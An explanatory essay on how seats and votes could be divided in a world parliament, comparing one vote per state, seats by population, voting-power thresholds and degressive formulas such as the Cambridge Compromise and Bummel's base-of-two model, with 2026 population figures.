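# How Seats and Votes Would Be Divided in a World Parliament

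## The problem in numbers, and the terms needed to discuss it

A world parliament is a proposed assembly that would represent the people of every country and debate or, in stronger versions, decide global matters. The idea goes back at least to the 1920s, when the founders of the League of Nations considered adding a people's assembly to it. In 1945 the British politician Ernest Bevin called in the House of Commons for a study of a house elected directly by the world's people. The designers of such an assembly must decide how many seats or votes each country gets, which is hard mainly because countries differ so much in size.

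### How unequal the states are

The United Nations has 193 member states. The standard source for their populations is the UN's *World Population Prospects*, and the 2024 edition is the latest that the UN Population Division lists. Its estimates stop at 2023, so every figure for 2026 is a projection. *All countries*, a table from the French Institute for Demographic Studies (INED), gives a world population of 8.3007 billion for 2026 under the middle scenario.

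India, the largest member, has 1.477 billion of them. Tuvalu, the smallest, has 9,362. That is about 158,000 Indians for every Tuvaluan.

The country figures in Worldometer's *Population by Country*, which come from the same UN data, show how the rest fall between these two. The ten largest states have 4.70 billion people, or 56.6 percent of humanity. The 128 smallest members, from Chile down, have 706.5 million, or 8.5 percent. Campaigners like to quote the figure for 128 states because that is almost two thirds of the General Assembly, where each state has one vote and important decisions need a two-thirds majority. (Two thirds of 193 actually rounds up to 129. Adding Somalia, the next state in size, brings the share to 8.8 percent.)

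The median member, Hungary, has 9.6 million people, while the average is around 43 million. Thirty-seven members have fewer than a million people each, and together they have about 12 million, roughly the population of Haiti.

India became the most populous country only recently. In the 2024 edition, India and China have nearly equal populations in mid-2022, at 1.425 billion each, and India leads from then on. By 2026 the gap is 64 million, and it widens by about 16 million a year because India's population is still growing and China's is shrinking.

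Many seat tables in the older literature use population figures that put China ahead of India. *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?*, a page by the UNPA Campaign, which lobbies for a UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA), gives China about 20 percent of the delegates in a purely proportional assembly and India 17 percent. With the 2026 figures, China would have 17.0 percent and India 17.8, and China's share of an 800-seat house would drop from 160 seats to 136. The page's ranges for formulas that favour small states, 3 to 10 percent for China and 2.8 to 9 percent for India, also put China first and are out of date in that respect.

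The old tables list the wrong country first, but they are still nearly right about how unevenly the world's population is divided among countries. UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, written when China had 1.3 billion people, puts the ten largest members at 59.3 percent of world population and the 128 smallest at 8.4 percent.

Pison and Poniakina (2024), in *The Population of the World (2024)*, give UN projections for 2050 in which India has 1.68 billion people and China 1.26 billion. Nigeria grows from 233 million in 2024 to 359 million, close to the 381 million projected for the United States. If a treaty listed seats by country, the seats would no longer match populations within a generation unless the treaty also contained a rule for recounting.

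Population figures also depend on conventions about whom each state may count, and a world parliament would have to negotiate its own. The UN's figure for China leaves out Hong Kong and Macao, which together have 8.1 million people, and the UN lists Taiwan's 23 million separately. Even with all three added, China would stay behind India. The figure for France covers only its European territory; the five overseas departments would add 2.3 million people, about 240 times the population of Tuvalu.

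Seven states can stand for the whole range:

| State | Population, 2026 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,476,625,576 | 17.8% |
| China | 1,412,914,089 | 17.0% |
| United States | 349,035,494 | 4.2% |
| Nigeria | 242,431,832 | 2.9% |
| France | 66,746,401 | 0.80% |
| Singapore | 5,905,748 | 0.071% |
| Tuvalu | 9,362 | 0.00011% |

Nigeria and Singapore are included partly because they rank in opposite order on population and wealth. Nigeria has 41 times as many people as Singapore. Pison and Poniakina report from World Bank data that income per person in 2023, adjusted for differences in prices, was about $121,000 in Singapore and $6,100 in Nigeria. A formula that counts money as well as people will treat the two countries very differently from one that counts people alone.

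### The bodies people have proposed

How much a seat is worth depends on what the assembly can do, and the proposals differ widely on that.

The UNPA, the more modest version, would sit beside the General Assembly and at first only advise. Its members would be politicians, including some from opposition parties, whereas General Assembly members are diplomats who speak for governments. The UNPA Campaign would let each state choose at the start whether to hold direct elections or pick delegates from its national parliament, but it eventually wants direct elections everywhere. We The Peoples' *A UN Parliamentary Assembly*, from a related civil society campaign, has the same two stages. Most of the published models have between 700 and 900 members, which the UNPA Campaign regards as about the most that can work efficiently. Supporters argue that the General Assembly could create a UNPA as a subsidiary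 body by its own vote, without amending the UN Charter.

A directly elected world parliament with the power to legislate is a much bigger step. Václav Havel, then president of the Czech Republic, described one at the UN's Millennium Summit in 2000. He imagined a United Nations based on two assemblies. One would consist of governments with equal standing, and the other would be elected by the world's population, with each nation's number of delegates roughly corresponding to its size. Together they would make global law, and the Security Council would answer to them. Many supporters of a UNPA hope it would gain powers over time and become a parliament like this.

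The remaining approach keeps the General Assembly and changes how much each member's vote counts. It is at least as old as the UN. In *Weighting of Votes in an International Assembly*, Sohn (1944) complained that the United States, with 131 million people, and Luxembourg, with 300,000, had equal representation in international assemblies. Each could appoint four delegates to International Labour Organization conferences.

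The fullest recent plan of this sort is in *The General Assembly* by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020). They would give each member state a weight that combines its population, the size of its economy and a share that is the same for all. This requires an amendment to the Charter, which two thirds of the members must ratify, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. They also want to phase in direct elections to the Assembly, which would turn it into something close to a parliament, so their plan does not fit neatly under one label. For the years before any such reform, they suggest in the companion chapter, *World Parliamentary Assembly*, an interim advisory assembly that would be more or less a UNPA and act as a kind of second chamber.

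### Seats for delegates and weights for governments

"How many votes should India have?" can mean two different things, and people often argue past each other because they have not said which.

The problem can be treated as one of apportionment, which is the division of a fixed number of seats among states in whole numbers. In a strictly proportional house of 800, each seat would represent about 10.4 million people, so Singapore's fair share would be 0.57 of a seat. Since each seat is held by one person, the rounding rule has to give Singapore one seat or none, and either is quite different from its fair share.

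The question can also be about weights. A state's voting weight is the number or share of votes that its delegation, or its single representative, casts. Weights need no rounding, so in a General Assembly with weighted votes, Singapore's ambassador could cast 0.57 votes, or 0.071 percent of the total, without any change to the seating.

The other difference is that delegates in separate seats can disagree with each other. Suppose India has 142 seats and its delegates split 80 to 62 on a proposal. India then moves the margin by 18 votes, whereas a single Indian ambassador with a weight of 142 would move it by 142 every time. Bloc voting means that all of a state's votes go the same way. A government's representative with a weighted vote automatically votes as a bloc, because one person decides how to cast all the votes. Delegates in separate seats do so only if loyalty, shared interests or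 pressure from home leads them to.

The UNPA's supporters rely heavily on this point. In the UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes*, Andreas Bummel, who wrote a 2010 study of possible seat distributions, stresses that the members would be "autonomous delegates" and that membership would not be based on states. If he is right, giving India 17 percent of the seats would not give New Delhi control of 17 percent of the votes.

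Delegates may not vote independently in every country. The campaign concedes that those from autocracies may to some degree follow their governments' instructions. It proposes secret ballots, seating by political group, and rules to stop governments from tracking how delegates vote or recalling them mid-term. A secret ballot would presumably help, but it would also keep voters from seeing how their own delegates voted. It is safest to state the assumption of bloc voting each time a calculation relies on it. The claim that "India and China together would have 35 percent of the votes" is true of a General Assembly weighted by population, but for an elected assembly it describes the extreme case in which every Indian and Chinese delegate agrees.

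### Why weight is not power

Even when bloc voting is certain, a state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Explaining why requires two more terms. The threshold is the share of votes needed to pass a decision. Voting theorists usually call it the quota, but the International Monetary Fund uses that word differently. Voting power is the chance that a voter's or a state's vote decides the outcome.

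Take an assembly of three states. A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1. The threshold is 51. These are all the ways in which at least one state can vote in favour:

| In favour | Votes | Result | States whose switch to "no" would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | fails | – |
| B | 49 | fails | – |
| C | 1 | fails | – |
| B and C | 50 | fails | – |
| A and B | 99 | passes | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | passes | A, C |
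| A, B and C | 100 | passes | A |

A state is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A is decisive in all three winning coalitions, B only in the coalition of A and B, and C only in the coalition of A and C. So B has as much power with 49 votes as C has with 1, because neither can pass anything without A, and A needs only one of them, which can be either.

The count turns into a chance if each state votes yes or no as if by tossing a coin. The other two states can then vote in four equally likely ways. A's vote settles the matter in three of the four: it makes no difference only when B and C both vote no. B's vote settles the matter in one of the four, when A votes yes and C votes no. C's vote settles it when A votes yes and B votes no. The voting power of the three states is therefore 75, 25 and 25 percent. (These need not add up to 100, because more than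 one state can be decisive in the same vote.)

If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, A and C together fall short, and the only winning coalitions are A with B and all three together. A and B are decisive in both coalitions, and C is decisive in neither. Although no state has gained or lost a vote, A and B now each have 50 percent of the voting power, and C, which previously had as much as B, has none.

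If the threshold is 100, all three must agree, so they are equally powerful, at 25 percent each, and the weights have no effect. The older international assemblies that Sohn described often required unanimity, which let small countries block decisions that everyone else supported. Giving the United States more votes than Luxembourg would have made no difference there as long as Luxembourg could still veto decisions.

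A proposal to weight votes is therefore incomplete until it names a threshold. With 193 states, no one can work out each state's power just by looking at a table of weights. There are 2^193 possible coalitions, or roughly a 1 followed by 58 zeros, so researchers use algorithms that count the decisive cases without listing them.

The weak point here is the assumption that votes are independent, like coin tosses. Allied states tend to vote together, and citizens of the same state resemble one another to some degree, which affects what a fair weight would be. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, a mathematical study of assemblies in which each constituency has one representative, the critical quantity is how much opinions vary within constituencies compared with between them. If everyone's opinions are independent, the extremes cancel out in a large constituency, so its representative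 tends to be near the political centre and is more often the median member, whose vote decides the outcome. A large state can therefore gain influence even without extra votes, and one well-known proposal, the square-root rule, would accordingly let voting weight grow more slowly than population.

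## Two simple rules: one vote per state and seats by population

The square-root rule is easier to judge when compared with the two simpler rules it falls between. One gives every state the same vote, and the other gives every person the same share of a representative. In the preamble of the United Nations Charter, the founders affirmed the equal rights "of men and women and of nations large and small", which commits them to both ideas. When populations are as unequal as India's and Tuvalu's, an assembly that strictly follows one rule has to give up the other.

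### How few people can pass or block a decision

Article 18 of the UN Charter, in the United Nations' *Chapter IV*, gives each member of the General Assembly one vote, which is 1/193 of the total, or 0.518 percent. The justification is Article 2, which makes "the sovereign equality of all its Members" a founding principle. In law, this means that no state is subject to another, however small. The UNPA Campaign traces this principle to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

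Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Important ones need two thirds of the members "present and voting", and these include the budget, the admission and expulsion of members, elections to the Security Council and recommendations on peace and security. If all 193 members vote, the threshold is 97 votes for an ordinary decision and 129 for an important one, and 65 votes against can block an important one. Adding up Worldometer's 2026 populations from the smallest member upwards gives the fewest people who could be behind each result:

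| Result, if all 193 members vote | States needed | People in the smallest such group | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an ordinary decision | 97 | 285 million | 3.4% |
| Pass an important decision | 129 | 727 million | 8.8% |
| Block an important decision | 65 | 78 million | 0.94% |

The 65 states in the last row have fewer people between them than Germany.

These proportions have hardly changed in recent years. In World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017), Joseph Schwartzberg of the University of Minnesota found that 65 states with 1 percent of the world's people could block a decision and 129 states with a little over 8 percent could pass one. Bummel, in *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century*, uses the campaigners' figure of 128 states with 8.4 percent of the world's people and adds that those states produce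 11.2 percent of world economic output.

The groups can be even smaller, because members that abstain do not count as voting. If 43 members abstain or stay away, 150 vote, and 100 votes are enough for a two-thirds majority. The 100 smallest states have 3.8 percent of the world's population.

It is hard to imagine any of these worst cases happening. The 129 smallest members include Israel, Lebanon, Cuba, Switzerland and Belarus, and being fairly small does not give them a common programme. The reverse case is perhaps more of a problem in practice, because the 64 largest states, with over 90 percent of the world's people, cannot pass even an ordinary resolution unless 33 smaller ones join them.

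### The case for equal votes

Lopez-Claros and colleagues want to replace one vote per state, but they state the case for it fairly. Sovereign equality rests partly on the right of peoples to govern themselves, and a people does not lose that right by being small. They also value the variety of nations in size, culture and forms of government. A minority may notice things that the majority has missed, so decisions can improve when small nations take part.

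Decolonization gives the first argument some support. The UN grew from 51 founding members to 126 by 1969. Most of the new members were former colonies, and each had the same vote as the country that had ruled it. In those years the Assembly passed resolutions pressing the colonial powers to set timetables for independence, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues think these resolutions did much to strengthen independence movements.

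One vote per state also has a practical justification, which even critics of the Assembly accept. Governments would have to carry out most of a world body's decisions, and Bummel expects most of them to refuse to join one that reduced their role too far. He would therefore keep one vote per state in a chamber of governments and take population into account in a separate chamber.

The argument from diversity is a good reason to give every state a seat and the right to speak, but it doesn't justify giving every state the same number of votes. A delegate from Tuvalu can offer an unusual perspective without having as many votes as India.

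Equal votes also protect small states less than they seem to. If the other 192 members agree on something, Tuvalu's vote will not stop them. Small states are safe only when enough of them vote together. Because the thresholds differ, it takes 65 states to block an important decision and 97 to block an ordinary one. A limit on what the assembly may decide would protect a single small state much better. Article 2 of the Charter already sets one by barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".

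Another difficulty with the appeal to self-determination is that the right belongs to peoples, but the votes go to states. Réunion has 886,000 inhabitants, more than each of 35 member states, but it has no vote of its own because it is part of France. Taiwan's 23 million people have no vote either.

### What counts against them

The most common objection to one vote per state is that it gives some people's votes far more weight than others'. The British journalist George Monbiot, in *How to Stop America*, calls the small members "rotten boroughs", after the old English constituencies in which a handful of voters chose a member of Parliament. He says a Tuvaluan's vote has 100,000 times the weight of an Indian's, and on 2026 populations the figure is 158,000. He compares this with the US Senate, as do Lopez-Claros and colleagues, where Wyoming has as many members as California and a Wyoming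 resident's vote therefore has about 70 times the weight of a Californian's.

Another complaint is that equal votes keep the Assembly weak. Schwartzberg is not surprised that states treat its resolutions as non-binding and often ignore them. The effect is clearest in the budget. The 129 members with the lowest assessed contributions for 2019 to 2021 together paid 1.6 percent of the regular budget, yet under Article 18 they could have decided all of it. Bummel points out that members have agreed to adopt the budget by consensus if possible, so they try to avoid voting on it.

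Some people have suspected that the weakness was deliberate. Grenville Clark, an American lawyer who took part in the debates before the UN's founding, believed that the great powers accepted equal votes because they wanted the Assembly to be mainly advisory and the Security Council to hold the real power. Lopez-Claros and colleagues are sympathetic to this view.

Equal votes did not by themselves make the Assembly weak. It has lacked binding powers since 1945, and for at least its first decade equal votes suited the United States very well, because it and its allies in Europe and Latin America made up more than half of the members. But equal votes do help explain why the large states would resist any attempt to make the Assembly stronger. Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann of Nicaragua, who presided over its 63rd session, wanted its resolutions to be binding. If India or China agreed to that, they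 would be accepting laws that states with a twelfth of the world's people could pass against them.

Equal votes also reward countries for splitting up. Czechoslovakia had one vote in the General Assembly until it split in 1993, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia now have one each. Lopez-Claros and colleagues note that the rule discourages political union for the same reason. The European Union's 27 member states have about 448 million people and 27 votes, or 14 percent of the total, while India has one vote for more than three times as many people. If the EU became a single state, it would lose 26 votes.

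Countries, Czechoslovakia included, do not split to gain an extra vote on non-binding resolutions. An extra vote would be a stronger reason to split in an assembly that could tax or legislate, and every dispute there over recognizing a new state would also be a dispute over the balance of votes.

### Dividing 800 seats by population

Giving seats by population removes most of the reward for splitting, because people bring the same claim to a seat whichever state they belong to. If P is the population of all the members together and p that of one state, the state's fair share of 800 seats is 800 × p / P. This almost never comes out as a whole number, so the house needs a rounding method. One of the simplest is the method that Americans call Webster's and Europeans call Sainte-Laguë:

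1. Divide the members' total population by the number of seats. The 193 members have 8.254 billion people, which gives 10.318 million per seat. This is the first trial divisor. (Dividing the population of the whole world gives about 10.4 million, but that includes people in territories outside the UN.)
2. Divide each state's population by the trial divisor and round the result to the nearest whole number.
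3. Add up the seats. In this case the total is 799, one too few.
4. Lower the divisor slightly if there are too few seats, or raise it if there are too many, and repeat until the total is right. With a divisor of 10.316 million, it is exactly 800.

The seat gained in the last step goes to Nigeria. Its result was 23.496 with the first divisor, which rounds down, and is 23.501 with the second, which rounds up. The seven sample states come out as follows:

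| State | Population ÷ 10.316 million | Seats | Share of seats | Share under equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 143.14 | 143 | 17.9% | 0.52% |
| China | 136.96 | 137 | 17.1% | 0.52% |
| United States | 33.83 | 34 | 4.3% | 0.52% |
| Nigeria | 23.501 | 24 | 3.0% | 0.52% |
| France | 6.47 | 6 | 0.75% | 0.52% |
| Singapore | 0.57 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.52% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0009 | 0 | 0% | 0.52% |

France would have a similar share of the votes under either rule. Much larger states would gain from dividing seats by population, and much smaller states would lose.

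With seats allocated by population, Czechoslovakia no longer gains anything by splitting, because the Czech Republic and Slovakia get one seat each and a reunited country would get two. Rounding can still add or remove seats when a country splits. If Portugal split into equal halves, they would have two seats in total instead of one, but if Hungary, which is slightly smaller, did the same, it would lose its only seat.

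Rounding hardly affects large states, so India has 10.33 million people per seat and China 10.31 million. It has a large effect on states with few seats. Fifty-one states get exactly one seat each, and their populations range from 5.2 million in Costa Rica to 15.4 million in Guinea, so a Costa Rican has about three times the representation of a Guinean.

Sixty-nine states have too few people for half a seat, so they get none. Kuwait, the most populous of them, has only 72,000 fewer people than Costa Rica, which gets one seat. Together, the 69 states have 95 million people, slightly more than Iran, which gets nine seats.

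A bigger house would help only a little. With 1,600 seats, 51 states would still have none, and Tuvalu would not get its first seat until the house had about 440,000 members.

In *To what extent would populous countries like India and China be able ...*, the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly rejects strict proportionality because it would push most countries to the margins. It would do so, but it would marginalize their people much less. The 128 smallest states would have 67 of the 800 seats, or 8.4 percent, which is almost exactly their share of the members' population. A harder objection to answer is that 95 million people live in countries that would have no representative.

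### The argument from the equality of persons

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is among those who defend a democratic world government on the ground that people are equal. Roughly, the argument is that a real parliament makes laws that bind individuals, and individuals have the same moral standing wherever they are born, so each should have an equal say in those laws. Someone who shares a representative with 15 million others has less of a say than someone who shares one with 5 million, so every seat should represent about the same number of people. Lopez-Claros and colleagues accept the central premise, that people are equal in rights and responsibilities regardless of nationality, and use it to criticize the present General Assembly.

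A defender of one vote per state can agree that persons are equal and still reject the first step in the argument for counting people. The General Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations to governments, and it makes some sense to count governments when they are the ones being asked to act. The argument for counting people is therefore fairly weak for an assembly that only advises governments, but strong for one whose laws apply to people directly, whether or not their governments agree.

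Even an equal number of people per seat does not guarantee voters an equal say, because children count towards the population but do not vote. Half of Nigeria's people are 18 or younger, while about half of Japan's are 50 or older, so an adult in Nigeria would share a representative with far fewer other voters than an adult in Japan.

Elections that are not free are a bigger problem. Using Freedom House's ratings from the early 2010s, the UNPA Campaign counted about 77 member states, with some 48 percent of the world's population, where it was doubtful that people could choose their government in sound elections. It raised this as an objection to the General Assembly, but a proportional parliament would have the same problem. An autocracy would get seats in proportion to its population, but its people might have no real say in who fills them, in which case their representation would be equal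 only in number.

Allocating seats by population could also encourage states to increase their populations. Lopez-Claros and colleagues concede that their formula, which counts population as one factor among others, gives states more votes if their populations grow faster than the world average. The reward would be larger under strict proportionality, where population is the only factor, but the incentive to have more children would still be weak at one seat for every 10 million people.

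### Districts that cross borders

The 69 states without a seat are a problem only if every district has to lie inside one country, a condition Monbiot would drop. His book *The Age of Consent* proposes a world parliament of 600 members, each elected by a constituency of 10 million people, according to The Irish Times' *Revolutionary ideas for global justice*. He said on BBC News that such a body would have a moral authority that no other global institution had.

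A commission would draw 600 districts with equal populations, and each would elect one person. The districts would cross national borders, so nobody would need to decide how many seats India or Tuvalu gets.

His numbers fitted a world of 6 billion people. With 8.3 billion, 600 districts would have 13.8 million people each, and keeping them at 10 million would take 830 districts. Under the draft Constitution for the Federation of Earth, the members of one chamber, the House of Peoples, would also come from districts of equal population.

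Papua New Guinea and the 11 smaller Pacific island states that belong to the UN, from Fiji down to Tuvalu, have 13.7 million people together, almost exactly the number in one of Monbiot's districts at today's world population. If they formed one district, Tuvaluans would have a representative, and their votes would count as much as anyone's. But four fifths of the district's people would live in Papua New Guinea and fewer than one in a thousand in Tuvalu, so a candidate could win easily without ever visiting the smaller islands.

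Cross-border districts give individuals almost perfectly equal representation but do very little to represent small nations as distinct peoples. Someone who thinks Tuvalu deserves a voice because it is a distinct nation would consider a seat shared with Papua New Guinea only slightly better than no seat.

The districts would also be hard to run. The states in a shared district would need a common electoral roll, common rules for candidates and vote counters they all trusted. States would compete over where to draw the boundaries, since a small change could decide which nationality had the majority in a border district.

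Monbiot wants the members to have no connection with national governments. *George Monbiot*, a hostile review from the League for the Fifth International, a Trotskyist organization, quotes his example of a member from Yemen whom the United States threatens with a cut in aid to her country. Monbiot writes that she could answer that her decisions have nothing to do with her government. The reviewer calls this naive, because the states would still exist and keep their power. The criticism is fair on this point, since her answer would be true but would not stop Washington from cutting the aid, and her voters would suffer for it.

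Districts of this size would be remote from their voters even without such pressure. In the Mail & Guardian's *The world according to George* (2004), the interviewer pointed out that the British cared little about the European Parliament and asked whether the world's people would feel the same about a global one. Monbiot admitted this was a problem, since democracy works best in communities. Any house of 600 to 800 members has this problem, but it would be extreme for a representative with 14 million constituents in a dozen countries.

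### Would a few giants dominate?

Allocating seats by population shifts power from the many small states to a few very large ones. On 2026 populations, the six largest states have 48.5 percent of the world's population and the seven largest have 51 percent. In the 800-seat house, those seven (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) would have 412 seats, more than the 401 needed for a majority. With one vote per state, they would have 3.6 percent of the votes.

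A two-thirds threshold raises the number of states needed to pass a decision from 7 to 17, but it also makes blocking easier. Passing a proposal takes 534 seats, so 267 votes against are enough to defeat it, and India and China together have 280. Lopez-Claros and colleagues warn that if population alone determined the votes, the most populous countries could in practice veto any decision that needs two thirds.

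They warn about a General Assembly with weighted votes, where bloc voting is certain. Two ambassadors who together held 35 percent of the votes could block a proposal that every other government supported. Because governments vote as blocs, Bummel would not weight their votes by population, but would account for population through elected delegates instead.

For an elected house, the calculation assumes that almost all of a bloc's delegates vote together. The seven-state majority fails if 12 of its 412 delegates, or 3 percent, vote with the other side. It would also need India to agree with Pakistan and the United States with China. The Indian and Chinese veto fails if 14 of the two countries' 280 delegates, or 5 percent, support a proposal that everyone else favours.

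Some delegations would be more likely to split than others. India's 143 delegates would come from many rival parties if they reflected Indian politics. China's 137 might well vote as one, because a one-party state would probably choose delegates who follow its instructions. That would make China the largest disciplined group in the house, with 17 percent of the seats. It would still need 130 votes from other countries to block a two-thirds decision, but a bloc of that size would often decide a close vote that required only a simple majority.

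## Formulas that favour small states by degrees

Most people who have designed a world parliament want something between equal votes for every state and strict proportionality to population. Large states would get more seats than small ones, but fewer than their share of the world's population would give them. This is usually called degressive proportionality.

The best-studied case is the European Parliament, because the European Union's treaty requires the Parliament's seats to follow this principle but names no formula. Only the mathematics applies to a world parliament, and a formula that works well in Europe may behave quite differently there because countries' populations vary far more. Germany, the EU's largest member, has fewer than 200 times as many people as Malta, its smallest, while India has 158,000 times as many people as Tuvalu.

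### The two conditions

The European Parliament defined the term in 2007. Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues (2011), in *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats*, break the definition into two conditions:

1. No smaller state gets more seats than a larger one.
2. The number of people per seat increases with population, so each member from a larger state represents more people.

Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2011), in *Mathematical aspects of degressive proportionality*, state this as two conditions on A(p), the number of seats for a state with population p. As p grows, A(p) must never fall and A(p)/p must never rise. They point out that income tax works the same way, with population as income before tax and seats as income after tax. Someone who earns more should not end up with less after tax, nor keep a larger share of their income.

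In this form the conditions allow ties, so they rule out very little. One vote per state meets them because A(p) is then the same for every state, and strict proportionality meets them because A(p)/p is the same for every state. In a house of 800, India could have anything from about 4 seats to 143, so two people who both favour degressive proportionality may disagree widely about how many seats it should have.

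The conditions can also clash once seats are whole numbers. Grimmett and colleagues imagine Greece, Belgium, Portugal, the Czech Republic and Hungary, with between 10.0 and 11.3 million people each, sharing 105 seats. Only an equal split of 21 each meets both conditions. If the house grows to 106, the extra seat has to go to Greece, the largest. Greece then has 513,869 people per seat, fewer than the 516,186 in Belgium, which is smaller, so the second condition fails. They proposed applying the second condition to the fractional seat numbers before rounding, and the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee accepted this.

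Słomczyński and Życzkowski prove that under any function that meets the two conditions, a merged state gets at most as many seats as its parts had separately. Apart from rounding, countries therefore can't gain seats by uniting or lose them by dividing. Strict proportionality is the only formula under which uniting or dividing makes no difference. Every formula that favours small states gives countries some of the reward for splitting that they would get under one vote per state, and the amount depends on the formula.

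### A base for every state, and the rest by population

The simplest formula gives every state the same number of seats and divides the remainder by population. Słomczyński and Życzkowski trace the idea to James Madison in 1788, and the Electoral College that chooses the American president still works roughly this way. In January 2011 a group of mathematicians meeting in Cambridge recommended it for the European Parliament. Their version, the Cambridge Compromise, has these steps:

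1. Give each state a base of b seats.
2. Choose a divisor d and add p/d seats for a state with population p.
3. Round the result b + p/d to a whole number.
4. If that exceeds the maximum for any state, cut it to the maximum.
5. Adjust d until the seats add up to the size of the house.

The European Parliament then had 751 seats, with between 6 and 96 for each state. The group set b at 5 and rounded all fractions up, and the divisor came to about 819,000. Malta had 412,970 people, so it got 5 + 0.5, which rounds up to 6. France got 5 + 79.02, which rounds up to 85. Germany would have had 105, but the maximum limited it to 96.

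Starting from a base of 5 and rounding up guarantees each state at least 6 seats. Grimmett and colleagues preferred this to the more obvious base of 6 with ordinary rounding, which they found too sensitive because an increase of just 8,000 in Malta's population would have given it a seventh seat.

Bummel uses the same formula for his world parliament of 2018, with a base of two, no maximum and a ceiling of 800 seats. Two is the minimum because he wants each country to send someone from the ruling party and someone from the main opposition. The calculation for 2026 goes like this. Two seats for each of 193 states use up 386, which leaves 414. The members' 8.254 billion people divided by 414 gives 19.94 million per seat. Rounding each state's result to the nearest whole number fills only 406 of the 414. Bummel had the same trouble with his older figures and stopped at 796 seats in total. Lowering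 the divisor to 19.5 million, as in Webster's method, fills the house exactly:

| State | Population ÷ 19.5 million | Seats, with the base of two | Share of seats | People per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75.72 | 78 | 9.75% | 18.9 million |
| China | 72.46 | 74 | 9.25% | 19.1 million |
| United States | 17.90 | 20 | 2.50% | 17.5 million |
| Nigeria | 12.43 | 14 | 1.75% | 17.3 million |
| France | 3.42 | 5 | 0.63% | 13.3 million |
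| Singapore | 0.30 | 2 | 0.25% | 3.0 million |
| Tuvalu | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.25% | 4,681 |

India and China break the second condition here, since India is larger yet has slightly fewer people per seat. This is the Greek problem again, and it disappears if one uses the unrounded fractions.

The choice of rounding method changes India's total by two seats. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (Brill, Laslier and Skowron, 2016) describes the main alternative to divisor methods, called largest remainders. Every state first gets the whole-number part of its share, and the leftover seats go to the states with the largest fractions. India's share of the 414 seats is 74.06, so it would get no leftover seat and would end with 76 seats. China would have 73.

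Bummel's published shares are 10.63 percent for China, 9.25 for India and 2.63 for the United States, or 85, 74 and 21 of 800 seats. To get 85 seats, China would need a fifth of the world's population, which it last had in the 2000s. With current figures, China loses 11 seats and India gains 4, which puts India ahead. The balance between large and small states hardly changes. The share of seats held by the ten largest states falls from 33.7 to 32.5 percent, and that of the 128 smallest falls from 35.9 to 35.8 percent.

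Measured by people per seat, a Tuvaluan has about 4,000 times the representation of an Indian. That ratio is a fortieth of the one in the General Assembly, but far higher than any in the European Parliament. Müller (2024) notes in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* that a vote in Malta can have almost ten times the impact of one in Germany, which is among the largest gaps in any democratic parliament. Germany's constitutional court cited this gap in 2009, reasoning that the EU cannot become a full parliamentary democracy if a close vote in the European Parliament need not reflect a majority of citizens.

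The same objection applies more strongly to Bummel's house, where about 160 of the smallest states, with some 21 percent of the world's people, would together have a majority of the seats. That is a big improvement on the General Assembly, where states with as little as 3.4 percent of the world's people can form a majority, but it is still far from majority rule.

Tuvalu would have many seats for its population, but its two seats out of 800 would rarely decide a vote. Medium-sized populations divided into many states cause a larger distortion. The 27 members of the European Union would have 75 seats between them, while India, with more than three times as many people, would have 78. If the EU were a single state, it would have only 25 seats instead of 75.

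Much of this follows from the size of the base. The equal seats make up 18 percent of the house in the Cambridge Compromise and 48 percent in Bummel's model. Because the EU expected new members, the Cambridge Compromise also discusses how to shrink the guarantee as the number of states grows. It favours limiting the guaranteed seats to a fixed share of the house, and works through the case of 25 percent. With that limit, a house of 800 could guarantee 193 states one seat each. India would then have about 110 seats, and a small country could no longer send both a government supporter and an opponent. Guaranteeing each state two seats within the same limit would require a house of more than 1,500 members.

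Bummel took the model from a study he first published in 2009, which contains four models. According to the UNPA Campaign, all four give each state at least two seats, and the total number of seats ranges from 675 to 809. Two rely mainly on population, and the other two also count a country's share of the UN budget as a measure of economic strength.

Bummel used the four models to answer the fear that autocracies would control a world parliament. From Freedom House's ratings at the time, he found that between 56.9 and 67.1 percent of the delegates would come from electoral democracies. India had up to 9 percent of the seats in models of this kind, so at the lower figure, a change in India's rating alone could have removed the democratic majority. Both figures rely on ratings that are now 17 years old.

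*Creating a World Parliamentary Assembly* (Schwartzberg, 2012) also presents four models. It attaches them to three stages in the growth of an assembly that would eventually be directly elected, and treats apportionment as something that should change with the assembly's role.

### Powers of population

Another way to favour small states is to raise each population to a power from 0 to 1 and divide the seats in proportion to the results. A state with population p then gets A(p) = c × pᵏ seats, where k is the power and c is a constant chosen so that the seats add up to the total. Seats are strictly proportional to population if k is 1, and every state gets the same number if k is 0. For values in between, a state with twice the population of another gets less than twice the seats. It gets 1.74 times as many if k is 0.8, and 1.41 times as many if k is 0.5, which gives square-root weights. Both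 conditions hold for any k from 0 to 1.

The power has a modest effect on countries of similar size and an enormous one at the extremes. These are the numbers of seats India would have for each seat of three other states, before rounding:

| Power | Compared with Nigeria | Compared with Singapore | Compared with Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 250 | 158,000 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 83 | 14,400 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 397 |

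Even if seats were proportional to the square root of population, India would have almost 400 for every one that Tuvalu had. A power function can therefore set the ratio of India's seats to Nigeria's, but in a house of ordinary size it cannot by itself give the smallest states a seat, so they still need a guaranteed minimum.

The Cambridge group considered power functions but decided against them because it thought they were harder to compute and explain than a base plus a proportional share, and it saw no principle for choosing a particular power. The last objection is serious for a world parliament, because every government could work out which value of k suited it best.

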